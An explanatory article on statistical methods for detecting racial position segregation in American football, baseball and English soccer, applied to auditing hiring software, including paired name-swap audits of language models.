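Marquez-Velarde et al. write in their results that Black players "are 99 percent less likely to be quarterbacks" than white players. The odds ratio in their table is 0.08 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.09), which means 92% lower odds. In the raw counts, Black players were about 91% less likely to be quarterbacks.

The difference between 92% and 99% changes the result a great deal. If Black players had been 99% less likely than white players to be quarterbacks, the data would contain about 11 Black quarterbacks instead of 93. The study doesn't explain the 99% figure. It may come from a different statistic, since 99.2% of Black players played a position other than quarterback, but so did 91.2% of white players.

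The same passage describes Black players as 4 times more likely to be defensive backs and 3.4 times more likely to be running backs. These figures are close to the odds ratios adjusted for era, 4.29 and 3.38. In the raw counts, Black players were about 3.1 times as likely to be defensive backs and 2.4 times as likely to be running backs. Part of the difference comes from the adjustment, and part from treating odds as probabilities. Society Today then repeated the mistake for a wider audience, reporting that Black players are "between 3-5 times more likely" to be running backs, receivers or defensive backs.

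None of these errors changes the direction of a finding, and the gaps are large however one expresses them. The errors would matter more in an audit, where the exact figure may decide whether a company has to act. Publishing the four counts behind each ratio lets any reader check the arithmetic, and the 99% is easy to correct only because Marquez-Velarde et al. published theirs.

### Why pooling many years misleads

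Combining years can create a gap that didn't exist in any single year. Suppose the warehouse hired 80 people from group A and 20 from group B in 2020, and sent 10% of each group to supervisor training. In 2026 it hired 20 people from group A and 80 from group B, and sent 40% of each group. The groups had equal chances in both years, but over the two years combined, 16 of the 100 people from group A got training and 34 of the 100 from group B did, giving an impact ratio of 0.47.

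Something similar affects the football figures. About 65% of the white players had their first game before 1993, compared with 39% of the Black players, so any position that was more common in the early decades looks whiter in the pooled counts than it was at any given time. Running back is one such position, since a newcomer in 2014–2020 had about a third of the odds of being a running back that a player of the same race had in the 1960s. The odds ratio for Black running backs is about 2.6 in the pooled counts and 3.4 after adjusting for era, so pooling hid part of the gap.

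Adjusting for era does not tell us how large the racial gap is now. The models that Marquez-Velarde et al. used allow each position to become more or less common over time but estimate one racial gap for the whole 60 years. If the gap closed in the last decade, the estimate would still mostly reflect earlier players, because only 14% of the men in the dataset began their careers in 2014 or later.

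Pooling all the years hides how much the share of quarterbacks who are Black has risen. It was 11.4% over the full period, but Society Today puts it at 20–25% since the mid-1990s. The share is higher still among starters. According to Andscape's *The significance of 16 Black NFL starting quarterbacks cannot be overlooked* (2025), there were three Black starting quarterbacks in 1992. Yardbarker (2024) reports 14 in the opening week of the 2023 season and 15 the following year. In 2025 there were a record 16, out of 32 starters.

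Sources disagree even on that last count. The St. Louis American's *Black QBs make history big plays in Week 1* (2025) found 14 Black starters in the same week. The figure of 16 is easier to check and probably better, because Andscape lists every player by name and team. With only 32 starters, though, a difference of two changes the Black share from 50% to 44%.

The available figures for 2026 are preseason projections. Cassius' *All Of The Black NFL Quarterbacks Starting In 2026* (2026) counted 15 teams with a Black quarterback who was likely to start or was seriously competing for the job. The list omits Kyler Murray, whom Andscape counted in 2025 and whom ESPN's *How many different Week 1 starting QBs has each NFL team used?* (2026) lists as Minnesota's starter. It includes Atlanta's Michael Penix Jr., who was still recovering from knee surgery and might not have been ready. Adding Murray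 gives 16 with Penix and 15 without him, about the same as in 2025.

An opening-week count also misses quarterbacks who first start later in the season. Across the 2025 season and playoffs, 63 quarterbacks started at least one game, according to Sports Illustrated's *Complete List of Every Starting NFL Quarterback for 2026 Season* (2026). Injuries account for many of the changes, but coaches also replace starters who play badly. Marquez-Velarde et al. cite research that found teams were more likely to bench Black starters than white ones. If that is still true, the opening-week count overstates the share of games that Black quarterbacks start.

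Half of the starters is also not the same as equal chances. If Black players make up about 74% of the league, as they did among newcomers in 2014–2020, then 16 Black starters and 16 others give an impact ratio of

(50 ÷ 74) ÷ (50 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.35.

This figure is rough because the share among newcomers may differ from the share among all players in 2025. It is still about four times the pooled ratio of 0.09, which includes backups as well as starters. The progress and the remaining gap are both substantial, and quoting only the 60-year figure or only the record of 16 leaves one of them out.

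### A comparison from English soccer

The Premier League, the top division of English men's soccer, shows how much the answer can vary between positions within a few years. Boykoff studied 1,444 players from the 2016/17 to 2022/23 seasons. At least two of three student coders judged each player's race from his photograph and nationality, and they dropped the 18 players they disagreed on.

Boykoff reports the number of Black players for every non-Black player. In 2022/23 this was 0.579 for the whole league, 0.581 for center-backs, who defend the middle of the field, and 0.553 for central midfielders. Dividing a position's figure by the league's gives the impact ratio directly, since

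(b/n) ÷ (B/N) = (b/B) ÷ (n/N),

where b and n are the Black and non-Black players in the position and B and N are the totals. For central midfielders the ratio is about 0.96, and for center-backs the two groups' rates are almost identical. Both are positions in which one might expect to find stacking. In an earlier survey of 14 professional coaches, which Boykoff cites, the coaches wanted center-backs to understand the game and central midfielders to have a good view of it.

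Black players were under-represented in both positions before 2019. But in all seven seasons, they made up a much smaller share of goalkeepers and attacking midfielders than of the league as a whole, and a larger share of wingers and center-forwards.

The evidence for the change is stronger for center-backs than for central midfielders. Boykoff compared three seasons before the league's anti-racism campaign with three seasons after it, and the p-value was 0.006 for center-backs and 0.042 for central midfielders. With eight positions to test, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck, if the tests are independent, so the midfield result could easily be due to luck. Many players also appeared in several seasons, so the data from different seasons aren't completely independent.

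Boykoff also counted minutes played, whereas the NFL data count every player once, regardless of playing time. He gives the example of a club with six center-backs, where the two white players get 80% of the minutes. Counting players would make white center-backs look like a minority, even though spectators would mostly see white center-backs. In the real data, the position gaps remained when he counted minutes, with Black goalkeepers and attacking midfielders far below the league share and Black wingers and center-forwards far above it. An auditor with shift records can likewise count hours in each role.

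## Testing whether skill, cost or choice explains the pattern

Counts can show that a gap is too large to be luck, but it could come from coaches' prejudices, the price of lessons or what ten-year-olds like to play. Researchers have argued over these causes for half a century. These explanations imply different patterns, so researchers can test some of them against each other.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
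|---|---|
| Stereotyping by coaches | Coaches move Black players out of central positions more often than equally good white players |
| Training cost | Players from poorer families avoid positions that are expensive to learn, whatever their race |
| Role models | Players choose early and follow stars of their own group |
| Body size and speed | The gap disappears among players with the same build and speed |
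| Hard-to-measure performance | The gap is widest where ability is hardest to judge |
| Statistical discrimination | Race matters most when a coach knows little about the player |

These explanations overlap. A boy may give up catching because he admires an outfielder or because he expects coaches to reject him as a catcher, and the roster looks the same either way.

### Training cost and role models

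In 1977 the economist Marshall Medoff argued that baseball's central positions cost more to learn. *Positional Segregation and Career Length in Major League Baseball in the 1990s* (Groothuis and Ducking, 2022) gives his order, from most to least expensive, as pitcher, catcher, shortstop, second base and third base. If so, poorer families would produce fewer pitchers and catchers. Because Black families had less money on average, position would correlate with race even if no coach cared about race.

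Baseball is expensive for American children. Groothuis and Ducking quote a 2003 magazine article in which parents paid up to $5,000 for a place on a travel team and up to $60 an hour for private lessons. These costs better explain why fewer Black children play baseball than why those who do play end up in the outfield, since an outfielder's parents presumably pay the travel team as much as a shortstop's do.

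If cost were the main cause, the gap should also shrink as Black families become better off. Medoff later reported that more Black players reached central positions between 1980 and 2000, when the relative status of Black families rose. However, the Society for American Baseball Research's *Baseball Demographics, 1947-2012* found that the spread of African American players across positions had "not changed much". Because it assigned each player a single position for his whole career, it could not detect a small improvement, but it should have shown a large one.

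College football offers a sharper test of the cost explanation. The sociologist Kyle Siler collected the positions and high schools of 41,484 college players, along with the median household income of the area around each school. In his summary for The Society Pages, Siler reports that Black quarterbacks came from areas where incomes were about $5,000 lower than for Black running backs, wide receivers and defensive backs. If cost explained the pattern, the quarterbacks should have come from richer areas. Among white players, income had no meaningful relationship with position.

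Siler argues that Black players get to be quarterbacks where coaches have few white players to choose from, and that those schools tend to be poorer. White players were five times as likely as Black players to be quarterbacks in four conferences of academically elite, mostly white colleges, but only 1.8 times as likely in four conferences of historically Black colleges.

That contrast fits stereotyping by coaches, but stereotyping may not explain all of it. The historically Black colleges had only 132 white players, and 42% of them were kickers, punters or long snappers (who deliver the ball for kicks). This left fewer white players who could have been quarterbacks, which narrowed the ratio. A Black quarterback may also choose a historically Black college because a richer college wanted him as a receiver.

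Money seems to affect what kind of quarterback a player becomes. Passing offenses need extra coaches and video equipment, which wealthy high schools can afford. Of the 50 top-ranked recruits who mainly passed, 39 were white and eight were Black. Of the top 50 who both ran and passed, 18 were white and 31 were Black. Some of the racial tasking among college quarterbacks may therefore come from differences in high school budgets.

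Pavitt thinks the role-model explanation is the most likely overall, though he doesn't rule out racism. Young Black players could look up to the outfielders Henry Aaron and Willie Mays, and young Hispanic players to the shortstop Luis Aparicio and later the catcher Ivan Rodriguez. Role models could plausibly explain why a pattern lasts, but they are a weaker explanation of how it began, because the first stars had to get their positions some other way. Jackie Robinson, the most famous Black player of all, also mostly played second base rather than the outfield. Rosters don't record what players wanted as children, so the main evidence for this explanation is that the others have problems.

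### Size, speed and power

Margolis and Piliavin proposed in 1999 that teams sort players partly by build. They found that Black players were bigger on average than white players, which would suit them to the outfield, and that Hispanic players were smaller, which would suit them to the middle infield. Hispanic players were well represented in the middle infield overall, but they were more likely than white players of the same size to be in non-central positions.

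Pavitt reports an objection from the baseball statistician Pete Palmer that pitchers are at least as tall and heavy as other players, so if size explained positions, there should be more Black pitchers. The size difference between Black and white players may not be stable. In Groothuis and Ducking's data on non-pitchers from 1990 to 2004, both groups averaged between 193 and 194 pounds, and white players were slightly taller.

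Speed is a more promising explanation. Black players in the same data stole 0.095 bases per game, against 0.038 for white players, and outfielders have a lot of ground to cover. *Occupational segregation on the playing field* (Sack, Singh and Thiel, 2005) repeated the 1999 analysis and added measures of speed (attempted steals) and power (slugging average, the number of bases a batter gains from hits per time at bat). Including these measures reduced the effect of race and ethnicity on position but did not remove it.

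The controls do not establish that skill explains the part of the gap that disappeared or that discrimination explains the part that remained. Players produce these statistics after teams have given them positions. A manager may tell outfielders to steal more often, and an outfielder who knows that teams want power from his position may train for it. The controls would then remove some of the effect of being put in the outfield. The remaining gap could also reflect abilities that neither statistic captures, such as a strong throwing arm.

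Groothuis and Ducking controlled for height, weight, age, experience and six batting, baserunning and playing-time statistics, and still found an enormous gap. The coefficient for Black players in the outfield, with catchers as the baseline position, is 3.383, and

e^3.383 ≈ 29.

This figure is an odds ratio, because the model uses white players as its baseline group. A Black player's odds of being an outfielder instead of a catcher were about 29 times those of a white player with similar size and statistics. Groothuis and Ducking describe it as odds of 29 to 1 that a Black player is an outfielder and not a catcher, which leaves out the comparison with white players. None of the controls measures fielding, which is a catcher's main job.

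### Performance that is hard to judge

Measuring how many runs a catcher saves by choosing the right pitches is much harder than reading a batter's record. *In search of an alternative explanation of stacking in baseball* (Lavoie and Leonard, 1994) argued that discrimination is more likely where coaches can't assess performance objectively, because a weak decision is harder to expose. This uncertainty hypothesis fits the shortage of Black catchers and middle infielders, whose value depends heavily on defense.

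If Black players are held to a higher standard, those who meet it should outperform their white teammates, and by more in some positions than in others. Lavoie and Leonard acknowledge that the hypothesis failed to predict the differences in performance between Black and white players, and they conclude that it works best combined with the older idea of centrality.

Uncertainty also makes room for statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by the believed average of their group because individual information is poor. A coach who does this need not dislike anyone. In the simplest model, the coach's estimate of a player is

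estimate = r × individual score + (1 − r) × believed group average,

where r runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how reliable the score is. Suppose two quarterbacks both score 70 in a scout's report, and the coach believes that white quarterbacks average 60 and Black quarterbacks 50. If r is 0.5, the estimates are 65 and 60, and the white player gets the job. If r is 0.9, they are 69 and 68, and almost any other information could reverse the order.

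The believed averages in the formula need not be true. They may be decades old or come from a time when only white quarterbacks had good coaching. In either case, better information about each player reduces the harm. Similarly, software that ranks applicants from a short form may give more weight to a postal code or school name than it would if it also had a detailed work sample.

### Hispanic players as a test

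Comparing only Black and white players does not rule out most of these explanations. Including Hispanic players makes a better test because they should also be scarce in central positions if several of these explanations are right. Many came from poor families, they faced prejudice, and a shortstop's defense is hard to measure regardless of his ethnicity.

In Pavitt's figures for 2018, Hispanic infielders played as many games as white infielders, although there were more white players overall, and Hispanic catchers had almost caught up with white catchers. He concludes that this contradicts both the uncertainty and the cost explanations. Discrimination doesn't explain it well either, unless prejudice against Hispanic players has declined over time.

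Splitting the group by origin makes the test stronger. The table shows each group's share of all non-pitchers, of shortstops and of catchers in Groothuis and Ducking's data, which count a player once for each season. The first column is calculated from their observation counts.

| Group, 1990–2004 | Share of all non-pitchers | Share of shortstops | Share of catchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 53% | 35% | 77% |
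| Black | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| Hispanic, Dominican Republic | 8% | 22% | 3.5% |
| Hispanic, Puerto Rico | 6% | 9% | 9% |

Dominican players were heavily over-represented at shortstop and under-represented at catcher, while Puerto Rican players were over-represented at both positions. Neither a general ranking of ethnic groups by coaches nor family income alone would produce that combination.

Differences in training might explain the pattern. Groothuis and Ducking suggest that Dominican and Puerto Rican players had better access to coaching when they were young than Black Americans did, and Pavitt mentions the growth of scouting and of the Dominican Summer League. Cost could therefore still be the explanation, if what matters is whether anyone pays for the training, not just the family. The figures are also consistent with the influence of role models.

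Stereotypes about specific positions also remain a possible explanation. A coach who believes that Dominicans make natural shortstops and that Black Americans belong in the outfield could help one group and hold back the other without ranking either group higher overall.

### Players who change position

The evidence so far compares different people in different positions. Following the same players as they change position tests the assignment decision more directly, because a player who has already been an infielder has shown that he wanted to play there, could afford to learn and was good enough to be picked.

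Pavitt summarizes a 1983 study by Guppy of players with five years of major league experience between 1958 and 1973. Among infielders, 47% of Black players had moved to the outfield five years later, compared with 26% of white players and 17% of Hispanic players. Among outfielders, 16% of white players had moved to the infield, compared with 9% of Hispanic players and 7% of Black players.

Guppy found no difference between first-year Black and white infielders in batting average, runs scored or fielding average, and inferred that discrimination was the only viable explanation left. Pavitt objects that these statistics are mostly irrelevant. Teams move players largely because of their defense, which teams in those years probably judged by watching. Fielding average is a poor substitute because it measures how reliably a player handles the balls he gets to, so a slow infielder who reaches few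 balls can still have an excellent average.

The objection is sound, but it is possible to work out how much it would have to explain. Suppose that teams moved 60% of weak defenders and 20% of good ones, regardless of race. To produce Guppy's figures, the share of weak defenders would have to be 15% among white infielders and 67.5% among Black infielders:

0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26%

0.675 × 60% + 0.325 × 20% = 47%.

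A difference that large seems unlikely among men whom teams had already chosen as infielders. Other assumptions give smaller differences, so this doesn't prove discrimination, but it shows how much defensive ability would have to differ to explain the pattern. An auditor of an AI system can get around missing skill data by submitting the same application under different names.

Speed could also complicate Guppy's result because a fast, capable shortstop may be worth even more to his team in center field. If so, moving him doesn't reflect on his ability to play shortstop. The move can still hurt the player. Baseball Prospectus quotes the outfielder Cameron Maybin complaining that athletic Black players get pushed to the outfield and then compete with each other for the same jobs.

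The imbalance also appears in more recent data. Baseball Prospectus found that Black players were significantly more likely to begin their major league careers at second base or shortstop than to stay there. About the same proportion of white players were outfielders in their first seasons as over their whole careers. These figures cover only men who reached the majors and count Afro-Latino players as Latino.

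Football players often change position between high school and college. In 1975 Eitzen and Sanford traced the positions that 387 professionals had played at both levels. Black players made up 33.8% of the former high-school quarterbacks but only 8.7% of the former college quarterbacks. Their share of running backs rose from 49.2% in high school to 69.9% in college.

The drop at quarterback is large, but sampling only professionals probably exaggerates it. The sample includes Black quarterbacks who switched to receiver and reached the NFL, but not those who stayed at quarterback through college and whom no professional team then wanted.

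Yost and Pitts (2012), in *Racial position segregation in intercollegiate football*, avoided this problem by starting with recruits. They checked which position each of 1,006 players played after joining a top-tier college program in 2008 or 2009. They then used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how race affected the probability of changing position. The model controlled for height, weight, 40-yard sprint speed, high-school statistics such as passing yards, and scouts' overall ratings.

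About 22% of the recruits changed position. At six of the eight positions, Black and white players were about equally likely to do so with the other factors held constant. But Yost and Pitts report that the probability of a move was 38.5% greater for Black quarterbacks than for white ones, and 31.7% greater for white running backs than for Black ones.

Those two percentages are marginal effects, which in a probit model are differences between probabilities, so they most likely mean 38.5 and 31.7 percentage points. If 20% of white quarterbacks changed position, an increase of 38.5 points would put the figure for Black quarterbacks at 58.5%, while a relative increase of 38.5% would put it at about 28%.

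When the model combined all positions, race had no significant effect on a player's chance of changing position. Black quarterbacks and white running backs were moving in opposite directions, and averaging across positions hid both patterns. An audit that only compares how often a tool reassigns each group could miss steering in the same way.

Yost and Pitts think statistical discrimination is the most likely cause. Colleges fire coaches who lose, so a coach who acted on prejudice would risk his job. The players probably didn't want to change position, since they had already chosen quarterback or running back, the two most prestigious positions on the team. And coaches may have seen more white quarterbacks and Black running backs succeed. On average, the white quarterbacks in the sample had thrown for more yards in high school than the Black quarterbacks, and the Black running backs had run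 for more than the white running backs.

The reasoning works well against the idea that a coach knowingly accepts a worse team, but less well against the idea that he is mistaken. If most coaches share a mistaken belief about Black quarterbacks, acting on it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. The averages don't resolve the question either, because the model already included each quarterback's own passing yards, and a coach who trusted those would have had less need of the group average. Passing yards also depend on whether a player's high school could afford a passing offense.

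Yost and Pitts included only the top programs because a quarterback might go to a smaller college to keep his position, so their sample also leaves out any player who did. Such a player may have come under as much pressure to switch as those who stayed and changed position.

### When controlling for experience hides steering

Adjusting for job title can hide unfairness in how people got their titles, and controlling for experience carries the same risk.

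Suppose a company uses software to choose project leads from 200 equally able people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. For years, managers have steered people in group A into support work, so only 20 of them have leadership experience, compared with 60 in group B. The software gives lead roles to 80% of people with experience and 10% of those without.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with experience | 20 | 60 |
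| Leads chosen from them (80%) | 16 | 48 |
| People without experience | 80 | 40 |
| Leads chosen from them (10%) | 8 | 4 |
| Total leads per 100 people | 24 | 52 |

The selection rates are 24% and 52%, an impact ratio of 0.46, but there is no gap between people with the same experience. A regression that controls for experience would therefore show no effect of group, and its arithmetic would be correct. The software passes on the managers' earlier decisions even though it has no rule about groups. If the new leads' experience counts next time, it will widen the difference.

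Research on baseball careers shows that controlling for position can change the estimated effect of race. Groothuis and Ducking estimated the chance that a player leaves the major leagues after a given season, allowing for his performance. Black and white players had the same chance when the model ignored position, but Black players were about 20% less likely to leave when it included position. Outfielders left at a much higher rate than catchers, and Black players were concentrated in the outfield, which offset their advantage over white players in the same positions.

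Controlling for experience can mislead even when ability varies. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and half of each group is highly able. In group A, 16 of the 50 highly able people and 4 of the other 50 have had a chance to lead. In group B, 36 of the highly able and 24 of the others have. Highly able people then make up 80% of the 20 experienced people in group A, but 60% of the 60 in group B. Among those without experience, they make up 42.5% of group A and 35% of group B. Group A therefore has a larger share of highly able people at each level of experience, although the shares are equal overall.

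So at either level of experience, group A's members are better on average, and choosing from both groups at the same rate undervalues group A. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (2020) deals with this kind of error. A collider is a variable that two other things influence, as group and ability both influence experience here. Looking only at people with the same value of the collider creates a link between the two influences, even if none exists in the whole population. Groothuis and Ducking suggest something similar happened in baseball, where Black players may have had low exit rates because only the best of them got a chance.

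Controlling for experience is right when auditors want to know whether the software treats two people with the same record differently. It is also reasonable when the experience clearly improves performance and the employer had no part in deciding who got it. For example, an airline can require flying hours even if some groups have had less chance to build them up, although it could also pay for training. The case for controlling for experience is weakest when the same company, or an earlier version of the same software, assigned the roles that provided it.

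*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) proposes a more formal rule. It divides the variables that connect group to outcome into proxy variables and explaining variables. In its hiring example, an applicant's address is a proxy for political belief, while community service is an explaining variable, which can justify a difference in hiring. A path through several variables is acceptable if at least one of them is an explaining variable.

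This rule works poorly for the project leads. The path runs from group to steering to experience to the lead role. If experience counts as an explaining variable, the whole path becomes acceptable, including the steering. An auditor who uses the rule should therefore ask how people got their experience before classifying it.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) take a different approach in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. They point out that a test can go wrong by leaving out a relevant factor, as Guppy's did with defense, or by including an irrelevant one. Their method uses all the available information to estimate how useful each possible decision would be, then compares groups while controlling only for that estimate. Last, it checks how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to differ between groups to change the result, much like the calculation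 for Guppy's infielders. They tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that traditional tests can mislead.

In the project-lead example, an auditor would first predict how well each person would lead. Since all 200 people are equally able, accurate predictions would be the same for everyone, and adjusting for them would leave the gap between 24% and 52% unchanged. If experience did make people better leads, the adjustment would shrink the gap by the amount that differences in experience justified.

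Good predictions are hard to get. The company knows how people performed as leads only if they have been leads, and the ratings may come from the managers who did the steering. Of the new leads, 64 had experience and 12 did not, so the company could compare how the two groups perform. If the 12 do just as well, the software is probably giving experience too much weight, though those 12 may be unusually strong candidates.

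A control variable can explain a gap between groups without justifying it. Between 2000 and 2018, NFL teams were slightly less likely to draft a Black quarterback than a white one with similar physical test results and college statistics, though the difference was only marginally significant. It disappeared when the analysis also controlled for scores on the Wonderlic, a reasoning test on which Black quarterbacks scored about one standard deviation lower than white quarterbacks. But other research found that Wonderlic scores did not predict performance in the NFL, and the league stopped using the test in 2022. If the test doesn't help teams choose quarterbacks, its scores don't justify the gap, even though controlling for them shows how it arose.

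A comparison can also be distorted if it covers only the people who stayed. Gregory-Smith, Bryson and Gomez (2025), in *Discrimination in Retention Decisions and Its Impact on Career Earnings*, studied what happens after NFL players' first four years, a period in which pay is largely fixed and teams can release players cheaply. Only 48.9% of drafted players last long enough to negotiate freely, and those who do get a large raise. Black and white players in the same position with similar productivity earned similar amounts. However, teams were about three percentage points less likely to keep Black players than otherwise similar white players, and differences in injuries did not explain the gap.

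A comparison of players still in the league therefore leaves out people who lost most of their potential earnings. An audit of only current staff has the same problem, so auditors should also include people who left after the software gave them a dead-end role and people who turned such a role down.

### Recording where the tool moves people

The studies of position changes had to reconstruct moves from rosters years later, but a company can log moves between roles as they happen. For each person, the log should contain the role they applied for, the role the software recommended and the role they finally got, with the date, the software version and the information the software used. The log should also include any override by a manager, because otherwise the company can't separate the software's influence from the manager's.

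With invented figures for 100 people in each group, such a log might show this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to be a lead | 40 | 60 |
| Software recommended support instead | 20 (50%) | 15 (25%) |
| Applied for support | 60 | 40 |
| Software recommended lead instead | 3 (5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Total recommended as leads | 23 | 53 |

The applications already differed by 20 percentage points, so the software added 10 points to the final gap of 30. Counting only its recommendations would attribute the whole gap to the software. It moved group A's lead applicants down twice as often as group B's, and moved group B's support applicants up four times as often as group A's. Guppy's data on infielders and outfielders showed the same two-way imbalance.

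The software could still have contributed to the rest, because people apply for jobs they have heard about and think they can get. A recruiter may have talked someone out of applying for a lead role, or a job site may never have shown it to them. *The determinants of Black quarterback pay in the National Football League* (2022) raises the possibility that discrimination occurs long before quarterbacks reach the NFL, and the recruits whom Yost and Pitts studied were already segregated by position when they left high school. If the company controls an earlier stage, such as who sees which openings, the log should start there.

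## Changing only the name on an application

Guppy's study of infielders depended on the two groups being equally good defenders. An auditor of an AI system can avoid this requirement with a paired test, in which two applications differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Any consistent difference in the answers then has to come from that signal. The auditor can also repeat the test thousands of times, which wasn't possible with baseball managers.

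### Tests of human employers

British researchers were sending employers invented applications by about 1970. In the best-known American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés.

They searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not associate those names with Black people, even though the records showed they were distinctively Black.

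Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67. Better qualifications raised the callback rate for white-sounding names from 8.50% to 10.79%, but for Black-sounding names only from 6.19% to 6.70%. The gap was wider among stronger applicants, so auditors who test only average applications could misjudge it.

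Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The impact ratio of 0.92 would pass the four-fifths rule, but the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, yet some companies favored men and others favored women.

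Both experiments used different résumés because a recruiter would probably have noticed the same one under two names. They assigned the names at random so that differences in résumé quality would average out over many applications. A language model that handles each request separately has no memory of the first copy, so an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

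Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 language models. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement, they invented four candidates, giving each an education, a work history, an age and a gender. They made two copies of every candidate, one with a name that readers associate with white people (a white-coded name) and one with a Black-coded name.

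Each model then received one copy at a time, along with the job's title, company and location. It had to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Four candidates for each of 6,006 jobs make 24,024 pairs per model.

GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both copies the same answer in 22,628 pairs. These pairs don't show which name it favored, so McNemar's test ignores them and uses only the discordant pairs, those with two different answers. In 953 of these, only the white-coded name got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-coded name did. The gap is

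(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

If the name made no difference, the 1,396 discordant pairs should split about evenly, with roughly 698 on each side. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from even:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

Subtracting 1 corrects for approximating whole numbers with a smooth curve. If names had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain this result. The test treats the pairs as independent, although each advertisement supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

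None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later clearly favored white-coded names. Four showed no clear gap and nine favored Black-coded names, although two of those nine results would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The table shows five of the 14.

| Model and release date | "Yes" answers | Only the white-coded name got "yes" | Only the Black-coded name got "yes" | Gap in points (+ favors white-coded names) |
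|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutral, then back toward it as the methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black-coded names. The evidence that older models favored white-coded names comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo.

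Gao and colleagues also say GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the gap among human employers, citing 1.6 points from Kline and colleagues. But Kline and colleagues' main estimate is 2.1 points, which makes the two gaps about the same. Equal gaps in points can still mean different things. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applications, so its impact ratio was about 0.98. But it rejected roughly 10.1% of applications with Black-coded names and 7.9% of those with white-coded names, so the rejection rate was more than a quarter higher for Black-coded names.

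GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7% of the total, but the differences went about equally in both directions, so the average gap was almost zero. It accepted only about 3,100 of the white-coded copies, and in 1,382 of those cases it rejected the otherwise identical Black-coded copy.

Some of this may be instability that has nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the models to choose their most likely answer every time, which reduces random variation but doesn't always remove it. An auditor can measure the remaining variation by submitting some applications twice, unchanged. If the answers differ as often as they do when the name is changed, the name isn't the cause, although an applicant who loses an interview to random variation still has reason to complain.

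### Whether the question changes the answer

Other audits have reached conflicting results, sometimes on the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favored women or ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two found a mixture. Lukk suspected that the form of the question caused these differences and tested this with requests for charitable aid.

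He wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent and education, and varied the names to suggest four racial groups and two genders. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among the people asking. When rating, the models gave Black-coded names 0.09 points more than white-coded ones, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian names. When ranking, they placed Asian names 0.067 places below white ones and showed no clear difference between Black and white names.

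These effects are tiny, but an auditor who asked only for ratings would report that the models favored Asian applicants, while one who asked only for rankings would report that the models penalized them.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding who needs urgent care). They took 12 applications or patient records from each field and put 40 names on each. Five recent models rated them, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in lists of four. Including follow-up tests, the study made 40,726 requests.

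Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: three fields, three question formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and female names against male ones). With that many independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 84%, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction. Their main test was whether the treatment of Black names in hiring differed between ratings and rankings. It also showed no reversal, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

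This doesn't rule out an effect of names. In hiring, Black-coded names got ratings 0.047 points higher than white-coded names (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092 before correction), about half the advantage in the charity study. Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. The estimates were in the same directions as his, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something about charity appeals, or on Vohra and Ravikiran's decision to allow ties in their rankings.

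### Could the audit have found a bias?

An audit that finds no bias is informative only if it would have detected a bias that existed. An auditor can check this with a planted disparity, a known bias added to the test data. For example, the auditor could lower every score for one group by half a point and see whether the usual analysis shows a gap of about half a point.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings.

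| Planted | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

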